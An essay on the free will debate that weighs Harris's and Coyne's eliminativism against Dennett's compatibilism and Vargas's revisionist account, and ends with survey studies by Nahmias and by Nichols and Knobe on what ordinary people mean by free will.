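Harris has also chosen a name that people use only to talk about a legend. Suppose instead that sailors had always stopped for fresh water at an island they called Atlantis, and that they believed its inhabitants were survivors of a drowned empire. If historians proved that the empire never existed, the sailors would still stop at Atlantis, and they would be right to say that it exists. Dennett's notary uses "free will" as these sailors use "Atlantis". When people say that God gave us free will and so is not to blame for our sins, they use it more as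 the believers in Harris's story use "Atlantis". The comparison with Sicily fits this religious use much better than the notary's.

The story favours Harris in one respect, because Sicily already has a name and people can discuss it without mentioning Atlantis. Harris can likewise say that people can discuss self-control without mentioning free will.

### Coyne's definition

In *Rob Henderson completely messes up when discussing free will* (Coyne, 2026), Coyne defined free will as the ability to have done more than one thing with "all the molecules of the universe" in place at the moment of decision. He therefore takes "could have done otherwise" to mean under exactly the same conditions, a reading Dennett rejected in the case of Austin's putt.

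Coyne allows that human behaviour may not be perfectly predictable. In *Michael Shermer on free will* (Coyne, 2026), he says an electron might jump in a diner's brain and make him order fish instead of a hamburger. The same man could then have ordered either dish with every molecule in the same place, so he would seem to meet the definition of free will. Coyne rules this case out in *Yes, We Have No Free Will*, an article for the magazine *Skeptic*, by adding that the decision must be "up to you". Nobody can will an electron to move, so a quantum event would not give anyone free will.

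This is a sensible addition, but it makes the argument depend less on molecules than it appears to. Compatibilists and incompatibilists were already arguing about whether a determined action can be up to someone.

Coyne also uses a definition by the biochemist Anthony Cashmore, whose 2010 paper made Coyne a determinist. Cashmore defines free will as a belief that something contributes to behaviour beyond the unavoidable consequences of genes, environment and any random laws of nature. This definition excludes even some libertarian accounts of free will. Kane's businesswoman chooses between her meeting and the assault victim by a process that obeys physical law, including whatever chance the laws allow, so she would lack free will on Cashmore's definition even if Kane were right about her brain. Because the definition requires free will to be an exception to physics, anyone who starts from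 it can quickly conclude that free will doesn't exist, but it is harder to show that ordinary people mean anything so specific.

### Religion and conversation as evidence

Coyne's broadest evidence about what people ordinarily mean by free will comes from religion. When the website Edge asked contributors which scientific idea was ready for retirement, Coyne (2014) nominated free will. He argued that rejecting it means rejecting the basic tenets of many religions, which require people to choose freely whether to accept a god or saviour. If genes and upbringing settled the choice, it would be hard to see how unbelievers could deserve punishment for it. This is good evidence that a great many people have had a libertarian idea of free will, but it doesn't cover every believer, since Calvinists think God decided in advance whom to save.

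Coyne also describes how people react when he tells them about determinism. In *The Atlantic denies the existence of free will* (Coyne, 2025), he recalls that a friend threw him out of the house and a jazz saxophonist threatened him for saying that the musician could not have played a different solo. Coyne explained that he wasn't questioning the saxophonist's skill, but this didn't satisfy the man. In *Sam Harris vs. Dan Dennett on free will* (Coyne, 2014), he writes that even the physicist Steven Weinberg, a firm determinist, resisted the idea that he could not have chosen otherwise at a given moment.

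The saxophonist seems to have wanted more than recognition of his general ability, which supports Coyne's case. Weinberg's reaction is harder to interpret. He may have held on to a libertarian belief that contradicted his physics, or he may have used "could have chosen otherwise" to mean the kind of ability Dennett describes, in which case he wasn't contradicting himself.

Coyne acknowledges that people don't explicitly say that something non-physical controls their neurons. He infers that they believe this from what they say about agency. In January 2026, he wrote that people are "not sophisticated enough" to distinguish free will from physical determinism. If so, they may never have considered whether a determined choice could be free, and it's doubtful that their concept of free will already contains an answer.

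Coyne also cites surveys, and he reports in *Two guys walk into a bar. . . and discuss free will* (Coyne, 2016) that Dennett eventually agreed that most people think of free will as a "ghost in the machine". Dennett did so, by Coyne's account, in a conversation that Harris recorded with him in a bar in Banff, Canada. Neither Harris nor Dennett changed his position. The concession was consistent with Dennett's view because he had always said that a mistaken concept would need correcting.

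### The complaint about compatibilists

Coyne thinks that compatibilists avoid an unwelcome conclusion by inventing new definitions. He imagines them admitting that a customer who ordered strawberry ice cream could not have ordered vanilla, and then insisting that she had free will in the only sense that matters. Yet they disagree about which sense that is. Some say she had free will because her brain did complex processing, others because the brain was her own, and others because nobody held a gun to her head. Coyne replies to the last group that the electrical signals in her brain are the guns. By April 2026, he counted at least half a dozen versions of compatibilism and observed that their views of free will conflict with one another (*My article in Skeptic*, Coyne, 2026).

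The variety of proposed definitions is a reason for suspicion, because someone determined to save a term can usually find something for it to apply to. But it doesn't show that every proposal is bad. Biologists disagree about how to define a species, and few conclude that there are no species. Eliminativists' definitions also differ. Harris talks about the conscious source of thoughts, Coyne about molecules, and Cashmore about something beyond genes, environment and chance. Nahmias finds further requirements in Harris's book, including complete control over all the factors that determine one's thoughts.

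Coyne also complains that philosophers accept determinism but are "remarkably quiet about it". He suspects they fear that the public would become immoral or despondent if it learned of determinism. He compares them to the Bishop of Worcester's wife, who is said to have heard of Darwin's theory and hoped that it was false or, if it was true, that it would not become generally known. Coyne quotes an essay in which Dennett warned that the doctrine that free will is an illusion would probably have "profoundly unfortunate consequences" unless someone rebutted it forcefully.

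Dennett's worry about the consequences doesn't mean he kept quiet about determinism or defended free will only for the public's sake. In his review of Harris, he says outright that the traditional idea of free will is incoherent and congratulates Harris on explaining this to lay readers. Someone can think a doctrine is both false and harmful, as Coyne does about libertarian free will. Coyne's complaint is more persuasive as a point about priorities. He thinks determinism has large practical implications, especially for punishment, and that philosophers should work these out instead of devising new versions of free will.

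### The exchange with Michael Shermer

These disagreements resurfaced in early 2026, when Coyne criticised Michael Shermer, the founder and editor of *Skeptic*, who accepts determinism but thinks people have free will. Shermer imagines a happily married man, John Doe, who has a one-night stand and tells his wife Jane he could not have done otherwise, given his biology and his luck. Shermer expects Jane to slap him before he finishes, because they both know he could have done otherwise. *A muddled argument* (Coyne, 2026) replies that Jane is only displaying the illusion of free will, although her slap may well improve John's behaviour, since vertebrates learn from experience.

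Coyne is right that Jane's anger doesn't prove anything about what John could have done. It also doesn't prove that she has a libertarian concept of free will. In Shermer's story she warns John to make the right choice if similar circumstances arise again, which would make sense if she merely thinks he is capable of resisting temptation.

Shermer calls his own view "self-determinism". He argues that no situation repeats exactly, that what people did in the past influences what they choose next, and that they are therefore part of the network of causes that determines the future. For example, he gets himself to go cycling in the morning by putting his bicycle in the car and laying out his clothes the day before. Coyne sees no freedom in being part of a causal network and suspects that Shermer's view relies on some magic. Shermer invites this suspicion when he says that the past is determined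 and the future isn't. His point that situations don't repeat doesn't help, because one can still ask whether more than one outcome was possible in a situation that occurs only once. The bicycle example requires no magic, though, since it is an ordinary case of the self-control that Dennett has in mind.

In his reply, *Free Will, Determinism, and Compatibilism*, Shermer borrows three requirements for free will from the philosopher Christian List. A person must be able to form intentions, consider several possible actions and carry one of them out. Coyne agrees that brains "form intentions, weigh possibilities, and emit decisions", but says that this leaves open whether anyone could have done otherwise. He has a point, because a prisoner can consider leaving through a locked door. But Coyne has accepted most of what Shermer means by free will and objects mainly to the name.

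Shermer and Coyne argue about emergence in much the same way. Shermer says that free will arises from billions of interacting neurons, just as inflation arises from millions of people buying and selling, and that nobody would look for inflation in the laws of physics. Coyne asks how a group of neurons could escape those laws if each neuron obeys them. That is a good objection to the view that a libertarian power emerges from large numbers of cells. But inflation is real and breaks no physical laws, even though no single purchase has it. Likewise, Coyne agrees that a brain can weigh possibilities, though no single neuron can. He can insist that a group of neurons has no freedom if its members have none only because he already takes freedom to mean an exemption from physical law.

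Coyne also claims that his definition is testable and Shermer's is not. He cites follow-ups to Libet's experiments, in which researchers predicted simple choices up to ten seconds ahead, and others in which electrical stimulation of the brain produced an intention to move an arm or lick the lips. These findings bear on whether conscious intentions start our actions, but they don't test whether someone could have done otherwise with every molecule in the same place. Coyne himself had agreed with Shermer in February that nobody can test that. List's requirements look easier to test, since psychologists can find out whether a person can form a plan and carry it out.

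Shermer acknowledges that he has defined the problem so that compatibilism works and that Coyne has defined it so that determinism works. He concludes that the problem is insoluble, perhaps because they are talking about different levels of causality. Coyne replies that the problem is semantic, and he seems to be right. But the problem need not be insoluble for that reason, because two people who agree about the facts and differ over a definition can still ask which definition is better. Coyne says the better one is whatever most people mean, though he does not apply this rule to every word.

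### Why correct some words and not others?

Dennett called Harris "a compatibilist in everything but name" and, according to Why Evolution Is True, called Coyne a "closet compatibilist" in an email to him. Dennett bases the charge against Harris partly on the word "author". Harris says that thoughts arise "unauthored", but also that his book would not have written itself if he had not decided to write it. Dennett suggests that if nobody is really an author, Harris should take his name off the cover. If Harris is the author in a modest sense that doesn't require him to be the ultimate source of his thoughts, he has corrected the ordinary idea of authorship and kept the word. Dennett thinks that Harris would have to distort the ordinary notion of responsibility at least as much as compatibilists distort the notion of free will.

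Coyne makes similar corrections. He says that people are responsible for their acts because "they are the people who do the acts", but not morally responsible, since that would imply that they could have acted otherwise. In September 2026 he discussed a case from the psychologist Paul Bloom, in which one man breaks his wife's nose while thrashing in his sleep and another waits until his wife is asleep and hits her on purpose. Both men are responsible in Coyne's sense, but he wants to punish only the second, because that man acted from malice and may do it again. Coyne therefore needs an idea of responsibility that takes account of a person's motives and how he is likely to respond to punishment, which is close to what Dennett offers.

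In the same post Coyne wrote that people "do deserve praise or blame", but explained that he meant only that praise and blame encourage good acts and discourage bad ones. He had treated morality similarly in June 2026, when he replied to Michael Egnor, a neurosurgeon who argues for intelligent design and who had said that there can be no morality without free will. Coyne answered that morality can simply be the set of rules that a society or faith approves because they help society run smoothly. People can follow, teach and enforce such rules whether or not they have free will.

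This is a reasonable reply to Egnor, but Coyne rejects the same kind of reply when compatibilists make it. Egnor ties morality to libertarian free will, and Coyne responds by defining morality in a way that doesn't require it. A commenter on Coyne's 2016 post had already argued that atheists don't let theists define morality as obedience to God, so they shouldn't let anyone define it in terms of contra-causal free will either. On Coyne's definition of morality, "morally responsible" could mean answerable to society's rules, yet he calls moral responsibility incoherent.

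Harris's own rule is to keep whatever survives close inspection. He thinks that choice, effort and reasoning do and that free will doesn't. Coyne is less sure about choice, which he has called an illusion. But Harris's rule doesn't explain why he may keep "author", since he says the feeling of authorship disappears when inspected. He could answer that people also use "author" in a plainer sense, for whoever wrote the book. Dennett can say the same about "free will" in the sense a notary uses it.

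They could better answer that we should correct a word if it is still useful once the false belief is gone, and drop it if the false belief was the main reason for using it. Whatever people think about the origin of thoughts, readers need to know who wrote a book and the police need to know who committed a crime, and "author" and "responsible" are the best words for these purposes. But without the libertarian power, "free will" only covers things that already have names, such as self-control and voluntary action. People also use the term to ask whether their choices escape prior causes, so telling them that they have free will suggests that their choices do, which Harris, Coyne and Dennett all deny.

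This gives Harris and Coyne a principled reason to treat "author" and "free will" differently, but it doesn't justify everything they keep. Coyne says that most people think moral responsibility requires a real choice, and they presumably think the same about deserving blame. If Tom hears that Maya deserves blame, he won't take this to mean only that blaming her would improve her behaviour. Coyne should therefore give up "deserve" too, by the standard he applies to "free will", or at least use it as sparingly as he thinks Dennett should use "free will". His separation of "responsible" from "morally responsible" is more defensible, because people can see which part he is rejecting. But a compatibilist who says that we have free will and lack contra-causal free will is just as open about what they reject.

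Dennett could also argue that the term "free will" is still useful. The notary wants to know whether the signer is competent, whether anyone has threatened her and whether she understands the document, and neither "self-control" nor "voluntary" fully covers all three. Harris could reply that the notary should ask the three questions separately. That would be clearer but longer, and whether it is worth doing depends on how often "free will" misleads people and how much harm results. Neither Harris nor Coyne says how to weigh that harm against the inconvenience of the longer wording.

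## Vargas's theory of how to revise the concept

Manuel Vargas proposes that we decide whether a concept is worth correcting by asking what people use it for. He agrees with Harris and Coyne that ordinary thinking about free will is partly incompatibilist, and he thinks people probably lack the libertarian power it credits them with. But he denies that this leaves them without free will. In his chapter of the book by Fischer and colleagues, he compares free will with marriage. In many places, marriage once made a woman her husband's property, whether he gave camels for her or received an ox for taking her. People kept getting married after they stopped thinking of women as property.

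Vargas also uses the example of magicians. The word used to mean people who could cast spells, but people now call David Copperfield a magician without expecting him to have occult powers. Dennett's joke about "real magic" complicates the example because, according to the joke, people still reserve "real magic" for miracles, even though they have revised "magician". If people revised one expression but not such a closely related one, analogies alone won't show whether they should revise "free will" or keep its old meaning.

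Vargas offers a method for revising concepts. In *The Revisionist's Guide to Responsibility*, Vargas (2005) argued that a moderate form of revisionism was more defensible than its critics had realised. He traces modern revisionism to J. J. C. Smart's 1961 article "Free Will, Praise, and Blame". In *Anchoring a Revisionist Account of Moral Responsibility*, McCormick (2013) also finds strands of it in Susan Hurley's work, but regards Vargas as the only philosopher to have developed it systematically by then.

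### Diagnosis and prescription

Vargas distinguishes a diagnostic account, which describes how people think about free will and responsibility, from a prescriptive account, which recommends how they ought to think about them. Most philosophers have offered one account for both purposes. A conventional compatibilist, for example, claims that people already have a compatibilist concept and recommends, usually implicitly, that they keep it. Vargas instead combines an incompatibilist diagnosis with a compatibilist prescription.

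Vargas separates describing what people mean by "freely" from improving on it because different evidence bears on each. Suppose a theory implies that Maya broke her promise freely, and most people disagree. Their disagreement counts against the theory if it is meant to describe what they mean, but if it is meant to improve on what they mean, the disagreement may come from the mistake it is trying to correct. Vargas complains that philosophers who offer a "cleaned up" version of common sense often switch between the two kinds of claim, leaving it unclear which objections apply.

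Vargas doesn't mention Dennett in this passage, but Harris had much the same trouble with Dennett's review. Dennett's case doesn't depend on which concept people actually have, but Vargas takes a position on what that concept is, so he has to defend his revision without appealing to what people already believe. Dennett also says, in the interview quoted on Why Evolution Is True, that philosophers must "somehow anchor" their work to the everyday concept. Vargas ties his account to what the concept does for people and is willing to give up some of the beliefs that go with it. Harris's charge of bait-and-switch is a modern version of Kant's complaint that compatibilism is a "wretched subterfuge". Vargas answers that a subterfuge requires deception and that he is open about changing the concept.

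Vargas bases his diagnosis partly on survey experiments and partly on how people react to the Consequence Argument. Compatibilists can resist the argument by reading "can" as an ability that people would keep under determinism. Vargas replies that hardly anyone reads "can" that way when they first meet the argument, and that it would not have persuaded so many people unless they already had incompatibilist beliefs. This is suggestive, but the argument requires people to hold the past and the laws of nature fixed, which may prompt the reading that Vargas thinks comes naturally.

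Vargas also appeals to history. Western thinkers since Plato have often treated the mind as separate from the physical world, and Christian theologians have used libertarian freedom to explain why a loving God permits evil. Many social institutions took shape among people who believed such things. Vargas thinks these beliefs could still influence the institutions even if most people in a country such as the United States turned out not to hold them. That may be so, but it would be better evidence about the origins of courts and customs than about what people now mean by "free will".

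People who accept this diagnosis and doubt that anyone has the libertarian power may conclude that there is no free will. Vargas objects that they need another premise. Water existed even when people thought it was indivisible, so eliminativists have to explain why free will couldn't also differ from what people believe about it. They also have to explain why people couldn't change the concept on purpose. If the National Football League voted to make a touchdown worth seven points instead of six, it would be worth seven. Vargas allows that free will may be less a matter of convention than touchdowns are, but he thinks eliminativists still need to argue that the concept can't be revised at all.

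### Weak, moderate and strong revision

Revisionists can disagree about how much to change. Tom, who lent Maya the money, says that she could have paid him with everything exactly as it was. A weak revisionist thinks Tom has misdescribed his own belief. He really believes only that Maya had the ability to pay, so he should correct his description and leave the concept alone. A moderate revisionist accepts Tom's description and advises him to drop the belief but still hold Maya responsible. A strong revisionist advises him to stop thinking of her as responsible too, at least in the sense that philosophers argue about. Vargas classes Pereboom as a strong revisionist, though he usually reserves "revisionism" for the moderate view, which is his own.

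Many traditional compatibilists are weak revisionists on this scheme. They thought that people who understood their own words would see that "she could have done otherwise" never conflicted with determinism. Dennett does something similar with Austin's putt when he says that people never really mean "under exactly the same conditions", although Austin insisted that he did. In his notes on further reading, Vargas says that philosophers often mistake Dennett for a revisionist. On Vargas's definition, a revisionist has to hold that people's actual concept differs from the one they ought to have. Dennett leaves this open, even though he calls the popular notion a mess and offers to repair it, which sounds like moderate revision.

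### What a revised concept has to do

After the diagnosis, Vargas argues that the concept of responsibility helps people organise, coordinate and justify treating one another differently. Judgments of praise and blame support gratitude, resentment, reward and punishment. Like most philosophers who write on the subject, Vargas takes free will to be whatever control a person needs to be responsible. A revised concept of free will should therefore pick out a kind of control that makes sense of these practices.

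Vargas sets two standards for the revised concept. The first, naturalistic plausibility, requires the concept to fit a scientific view of the world and depend as little as possible on future discoveries. Kane's libertarian theory does badly by this standard because it depends on his speculation about chaos and quantum events in the brain being correct. The second standard is normative adequacy. Vargas (2006) says in *On the Importance of History for Responsible Agency* that the revised concept has to justify a sizable part of our practices, attitudes and beliefs about responsibility, in a way that fits the other moral norms we have good reason to accept.

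Vargas also has a moral reason for wanting a theory that doesn't depend on speculative science. He imagines a prisoner who asks why his punishment is justified. If the justification presupposes libertarian free will, his jailers can only say that he deserves the punishment if he has that power, and that they hope he does. Vargas thinks it is wrong to harm someone on the basis of a hope.

A revisionist can't answer every counterexample by saying that common sense is mistaken. Vargas allows him to revise only what comes from the troubled picture of agency and what he can repair without relying on that picture. He also warns against "revisionism on the cheap", which means relabeling an existing compatibilist theory as a recommendation. Such theories tend to include features meant only to match common intuitions, which a revisionist may not need. Vargas gives no precise test for which beliefs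 belong to the troubled picture, and much of his dispute with Pereboom is about whether desert is part of it.

Vargas tests whether the concept of free will needs its libertarian element by describing Max, who has as much control over his actions as anyone could have but lives in a deterministic world. Max weighs his options and acts on what he thinks best. If his brain suddenly became indeterministic in just the way libertarians want, his deliberations would seem the same to him. He would have no more control than before, and whatever gave rise to his options would still be outside his control. Vargas concludes that indeterminism preserves a flattering picture of ourselves but does little else. This makes it reasonable to drop indeterminism from the concept, but it doesn't show that Max's control is enough to justify everything people do when they blame someone. Their blame may depend on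 something that neither determinism nor indeterminism can provide.

### The agency cultivation model

Vargas uses the term "responsibility system" for the norms of praise and blame and the attitudes, judgments and practices that go with them. He argues that the system is justified because over time it makes people better at noticing moral considerations and acting on them. If someone ignores a friend's feelings and the friend blames him, the sting of disapproval draws his attention to what he had missed. Vargas developed this account further in *Building Better Beings* (2013), where he calls it the agency cultivation model.

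On this account, a person has free will when she can detect moral considerations and govern her behaviour by them. Determinism doesn't rule out this capacity. People teach dogs to be gentle with children by rewarding and scolding them, and this would still work if every movement a dog made had a determining cause. Vargas sees no reason why human beings, who can be sensitive to many more considerations than dogs, should need indeterminism to do what a dog can do without it. A person can also fail to use this capacity and still have it, just as someone who knows how to dance the merengue still knows how when she is asleep.

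The capacity depends on circumstances. Vargas says that his own power to refuse another shot of tequila may vanish when his brother enters the room. He expects that people sometimes lack free will where they assume they have it, and occasionally have more than they think. His proposal could therefore change particular judgments of blame as well as the theory behind them.

In Maya's case, we first ask whether she was a responsible agent when she spent the money. She was, because she knew that her promise gave her a reason to pay and she was able to act on such reasons. We then ask how the norms of blame apply to a competent adult who breaks a promise to pay for a weekend away. They presumably permit Tom to resent it. If she had spent the money on an urgent operation for her child, they might excuse her, though she would have been just as much a responsible agent.

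Tom can blame Maya without thinking about her moral development. Vargas compares blame to calling fouls in a sport. Calling fouls makes for a better game, but a referee calls one because he has seen a player break a rule, without weighing the benefits. Tom likewise blames Maya because she broke her promise, and only the norm he relies on has to be justified by its effects. Older theories that justified blame by its influence on behaviour seemed to imply that people should blame whomever it was useful to blame. Among philosophers who had discussed these theories, Vargas found only Dennett defending them, in *Elbow Room*, and critics widely attacked him for it. Vargas's version doesn't require every act of blame to do some good.

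Vargas's theory might seem to permit blaming an innocent person if this made everyone else behave better. Vargas answers that the norms of blame must also conform to the right theory of ethics, whatever it turns out to be. A Kantian theory, for example, forbids using people merely as a means, and so forbids scapegoating. This protects the innocent, but the protection comes entirely from the added ethical theory, not from the aim of cultivating better agents.

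On Vargas's model, people can be responsible for what they do while they lack the relevant capacities. For example, a driver may be too drunk to respond to moral considerations when he hits a pedestrian. Vargas still holds him responsible because he had the capacity when he started drinking and could have foreseen that he would lose it. Blaming such people encourages them to preserve their judgment. Nobody checks whether a raccoon that raids the bins had the capacity earlier, because there is no reason to think it ever did.

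### Is the revised practice justified or only useful?

McCormick asks why anyone ought to adopt the concept that Vargas recommends, and calls this the normativity-anchoring problem. She thinks he has a good answer to the reference-anchoring problem, the worry that a revised concept might no longer be about responsibility. Michael McKenna and Pereboom each raised a version of that worry, and Vargas replied to both in *Revisionism about Free Will* (2009). McCormick thinks attention to the reference-anchoring problem had distracted from the normativity-anchoring problem, which she considers more serious.

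On Vargas's account, the value of praise and blame depends on the value of the agents they produce. McCormick distinguishes three claims that are easy to confuse. The first, that people value being responsive to moral considerations, is obviously true. The second, that this responsiveness really is valuable, doesn't follow from the first, since people often value things that aren't valuable. The third, that people should continue any practice that promotes this responsiveness, doesn't follow from the second, because there may be a better way to promote it. Pereboom, for instance, thinks moral admonition and encouragement would be enough to improve people, without anyone treating them as deserving blame.

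McCormick believes that conventional theorists avoid the problem. They hold that the best account of responsibility is the one that best fits our considered intuitions, so they need no further reason to endorse it. Vargas gave up this answer when he argued that our intuitions may be poor evidence of what responsibility is. If he says that responsiveness to moral considerations is intuitively valuable, she wants to know why we should trust that intuition more than the ones about free will.

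Vargas can answer this part of the objection. He distrusts intuitions about free will because they rest on a picture of agency he finds no evidence for. The belief that it is good to notice when you're hurting somebody doesn't rest on that picture. In his 2006 article, Vargas also argued that any credible moral theory, whether Kantian or consequentialist, gives us reason to care whether people can respond to moral reasons, because morality can't guide those who can't. A philosopher who thinks all moral claims are false would not accept this, but she would also have to reject every rival account of moral responsibility.

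The possibility of better alternatives is a more serious problem. McCormick concludes that a revisionist must show that praise and blame are the *only* way to promote the value in question. This seems too demanding, because people can have good reason to keep a practice that works better than the alternatives. Vargas claims that the responsibility system does work better, but he offers little evidence. He says it is plausible that praise and blame make people more attentive to morality, and he doesn't compare them with the gentler practice that Pereboom describes. McCormick doubts that blame would turn out to work better, given the hostile emotions that come with it. Blame also hurts people, and Vargas's own argument about the prisoner implies that those who inflict harm need more than a hope that it is justified.

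Vargas could reply, as he does in *Building Better Beings*, that people should give up their standing commitments only as a last resort. This gives existing practices the benefit of the doubt, but harmful practices should get less of it. He also accepts in the book, as anyone who justifies a practice by its results must, that the justification may not last, since a change in social conditions could alter what praise and blame achieve.

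Some conventional compatibilists might object that they also distinguish what people think from what people ought to think. McCormick replies that they would then face the same problem as Vargas but have less of an answer to it, because Vargas has at least proposed a justification.

### Can responsibility do without basic desert?

Pereboom doubts that Vargas has kept responsibility in the sense under dispute. In his reply in the volume by Fischer and colleagues, he accepts that a person can be responsible in the sense that others may legitimately call on her to improve. They can ask Maya why she spent the money and whether she thinks it was right. But determinism seemed to threaten basic desert, and no incompatibilist ever supposed that it threatened the kind of responsibility Pereboom accepts. If Vargas gives up basic desert, the critic can say that he has eliminated responsibility and given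 its name to something else.

Vargas wants to keep attitudes that look back at what a person did, such as resentment, but Pereboom thinks that these presuppose basic desert. Suppose that someone reads about a vicious murder and wants the killer to suffer. Her wish fades when she learns that he was horribly mistreated as a child and that this made him what he is. Pereboom thinks it fades because she no longer believes he deserves to suffer. If he is right, Vargas must either defend basic desert against incompatibilist arguments or admit that people who resent wrongdoers are making a mistake.

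Vargas rejects the choice because he thinks desert can be real without being basic. The fastest runner at a meet deserves the gold medal and a speeding driver deserves a ticket, although both depend on social rules and practices as well as on what the person did. He suggests that moral desert may work the same way. On this view, people deserve blame if they can respond to moral considerations and they violate the norms of the responsibility system, and no deeper kind of desert is required. He grants that people may want a deeper kind, but he doubts that they ever meant that by "deserve".

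Vargas's own diagnosis makes that last remark hard to accept. Nobody thinks a runner would have to return her medal if determinism were true. If ordinary people think determinism would threaten moral blame, as he argues, they probably have in mind a kind of desert that medals and speeding tickets don't involve. He would do better to rely on his other answer, that people can revise ordinary desert even if it is basic.

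The two men's disagreement also affects how they treat Pereboom's best-known argument, which compares four versions of a story in which Plum murders White. In the first, neuroscientists manipulate Plum's brain directly. In the second, they programmed him in advance. In the third, his home and community trained him to be as he is, and in the fourth, he is the product of ordinary deterministic causes. Pereboom sees no difference between one case and the next that matters for responsibility. He concludes that since Plum isn't responsible in the first case, nobody is responsible in a deterministic world.

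Vargas admits that common sense gives little basis for distinguishing these cases, but he thinks a revisionist can do so. Blaming Plum while others are manipulating his brain would hardly help to form better agents. If earlier programming made it unusually hard for him to behave well, he may deserve less than full blame. He deserves full blame in the last case, and probably in the case of ordinary upbringing too, because the moral demands on him were reasonable. These distinctions are principled, but they concern when blame serves a purpose and what people can reasonably expect of one another, whereas Pereboom was asking what Plum deserves apart from those considerations.

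Caruso and Morris's example of an all-knowing judge shows the difference. Vargas accepts that the reasons for blaming someone weaken or disappear if that person always has been or always will be beyond moral influence. The dead will always be beyond it, so he seems to have no reason to say that the judge should make the wicked suffer after death. Anyone who thinks the judge should do so believes in a kind of desert that the agency cultivation model leaves out.

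Vargas can leave basic desert out of the concept and still disagree with Pereboom about more than a word. Pereboom would let people use "free will" for the control required by his "moral improvement" sense of responsibility, provided they also kept the idea of basic desert, so that they could recognise their retributive feelings as irrational. But he wants Tom to regard his resentment of Maya as unjustified, and to replace it where he can with something like moral sadness. Vargas thinks Tom's resentment may be entirely justified. If Pereboom is right that resentment always includes the thought that the other person deserves it in the basic sense, Vargas has to revise the emotion as well as the concept. If people can resent a broken promise without that thought, Vargas can keep much of the ordinary blame that Pereboom would give up.

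## What ordinary people mean by free will

Vargas, Harris and Coyne hold that ordinary ideas about free will conflict at least partly with determinism, while conventional compatibilists hold that they don't. Philosophers on both sides used to rely on their own sense of what people think, or on what students said in class. Since the early 2000s, researchers have surveyed thousands of people, usually by describing a deterministic world and asking whether someone in it acts freely or deserves blame.

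### Jeremy and the supercomputer

Dennett cites a small survey against Harris. In *Surveying Freedom*, Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2005) questioned undergraduates at Florida State University who had not yet studied the free will debate. They avoided the word "determinism" because people in earlier trials had variously defined it as the lack of free will, having a set fate, or being resolute. Instead, they described a supercomputer that is given all the laws of nature and the exact state of the world on a day in 2150, twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born. It deduces that Jeremy will rob a bank at 6 p.m. on January 26, 2195, and he does so as predicted.

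Most students thought such a prediction was impossible, so the researchers asked them to imagine that the computer existed anyway. Sixteen of 21 students (76 percent) then said that Jeremy robbed the bank of his own free will. Among students who instead read that he saved a child from a burning building, 68 percent said he did so freely, as did 79 percent of those who read that he went jogging. When the researchers asked two more groups about responsibility, 83 percent blamed Jeremy for the robbery and 88 percent thought he deserved praise for the rescue.

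Students were less consistent about whether Jeremy could have chosen otherwise. While 67 percent said he could have chosen not to rob the bank, 62 percent denied he could have chosen not to save the child. A different group of students answered each question, but if the groups were alike, at least 30 percent would have said both that Jeremy saved the child freely and that he had no alternative. These students would not share Coyne's definition of free will as the ability to have done something else.

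The second story was about identical twins in a world where genes and upbringing completely cause everyone's beliefs and values. The selfish Jerksons adopt Fred, and the kindly Kindersons adopt Barney. As adults, each finds a wallet containing $1,000. Each thinks it over, and Fred keeps the money while Barney returns it. Of 34 students, 26 (again 76 percent) said that both men acted of their own free will. Smaller majorities thought that Fred deserved blame (60 percent) and that Barney deserved praise (64 percent).

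In Why Evolution Is True's *Another paper on “folk intuitions” about free will* (2014), Coyne summarised the study as concluding that the average person is a compatibilist. Nahmias and colleagues more cautiously said that most people had not given incompatibilist answers about these cases. They explicitly did not endorse the stronger claim that people have compatibilist intuitions, but they thought incompatibilists could no longer claim common sense for their side without evidence.

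Harris objects that the students had not understood determinism. He finds the researchers' own doubts about the study more convincing than their interpretation of it. They admit, for example, that some students may have been so sure Jeremy acted freely that they decided the story couldn't be fully deterministic. The researchers excluded anyone who failed a question about whether the computer could predict everything, but a student could answer correctly and still forget what the answer implies for Jeremy. Harris thinks the study mainly shows that people find libertarian free will so compelling that they have trouble thinking clearly about determinism.

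Two of the researchers' other results count somewhat against him. In one trial version, the computer deduces that it is physically impossible for Jeremy not to rob the bank, and the answers followed the same pattern. Nahmias also gave the twin story to his own students after two weeks of classes on free will, when they presumably knew what determinism was, and 83 percent said that Fred and Barney acted freely. But Nahmias is a compatibilist, and about half of the students said that studying the debate had influenced their answers, so they were no longer good examples of people who had never thought about free will.

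Whether people call a deliberate act free also seems to depend on what they are told about its causes. When the researchers described someone whose brain a neuroscientist had manipulated, participants almost unanimously said that he was neither free nor responsible. If that result holds up, ordinary people distinguish manipulation from determinism, a distinction that Pereboom's argument about Plum is meant to rule out. Vargas may have conceded too much when he said that common sense gives little basis for it.

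### One murderer and people in general

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from Nichols and Knobe's *Moral Responsibility and Determinism* (2007). They suspected that stories about wrongdoers provoke emotions that lead people away from their own theory of responsibility. To test this, they described two universes to students at the University of Utah. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything that happens, so when John decides to have French fries, he has to decide that way given the past. Universe B is the same except that earlier events don't completely cause human decisions, so when Mary decides to have French fries, she could have decided on something else given the same past.

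"Moral Responsibility and Determinism" (Nichols and Knobe, 2007) reports a study in which students read about two universes. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including human decisions. In Universe B, earlier events don't completely cause human decisions, so a person could have decided differently even if everything before the decision had been the same. More than 90 percent of the students said that our universe is more like Universe B. The power to decide differently in this way is very close to libertarian free will, so the result is good evidence that people ordinarily believe they have it. It doesn't yet show that they think nobody could be free or responsible without it.

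Nichols and Knobe asked some of the students whether a person in Universe A can be fully morally responsible, and 86 percent said no. Others read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and burns down his house with his wife and three children inside so that he can be with his secretary. Of these students, 72 percent said Bill was fully morally responsible. When the researchers shortened the description of the murder to one sentence, the students split evenly.

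Unlike the general question, the murder case is about a particular person, and it is also horrifying. To separate these two differences, Nichols and Knobe compared two particular people in Universe A, a man who cheats on his taxes and a man who stalks and rapes a stranger. Most students said that the tax cheat could not be fully responsible, but a clear majority said that the rapist could. In Universe B, most thought that either man could be fully responsible. Strong emotion seems to make people overlook determinism when they judge someone, and Nichols and Knobe lean towards treating the less emotional answers as people's real view.

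Nichols and Knobe acknowledge another explanation, that emotions are part of how people competently judge responsibility. People with certain emotional deficits make bizarre moral judgments, so reasoning without emotion does not always lead to better judgments. An abstract question may also be a poor way to find out what concept someone has. As they point out, nobody would study people's command of language by asking them for the principles of syntax.

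Emotion also can't explain why 79 percent of Nahmias's students said that Jeremy went jogging of his own free will. Nichols and Knobe prefer to ask about moral responsibility, and they discount answers about "free will" because philosophers have made it a technical term. That is sensible for their purpose, but Dennett and Harris disagree about "free will" itself, so the answers about jogging are more relevant to their dispute than the answers about murder.
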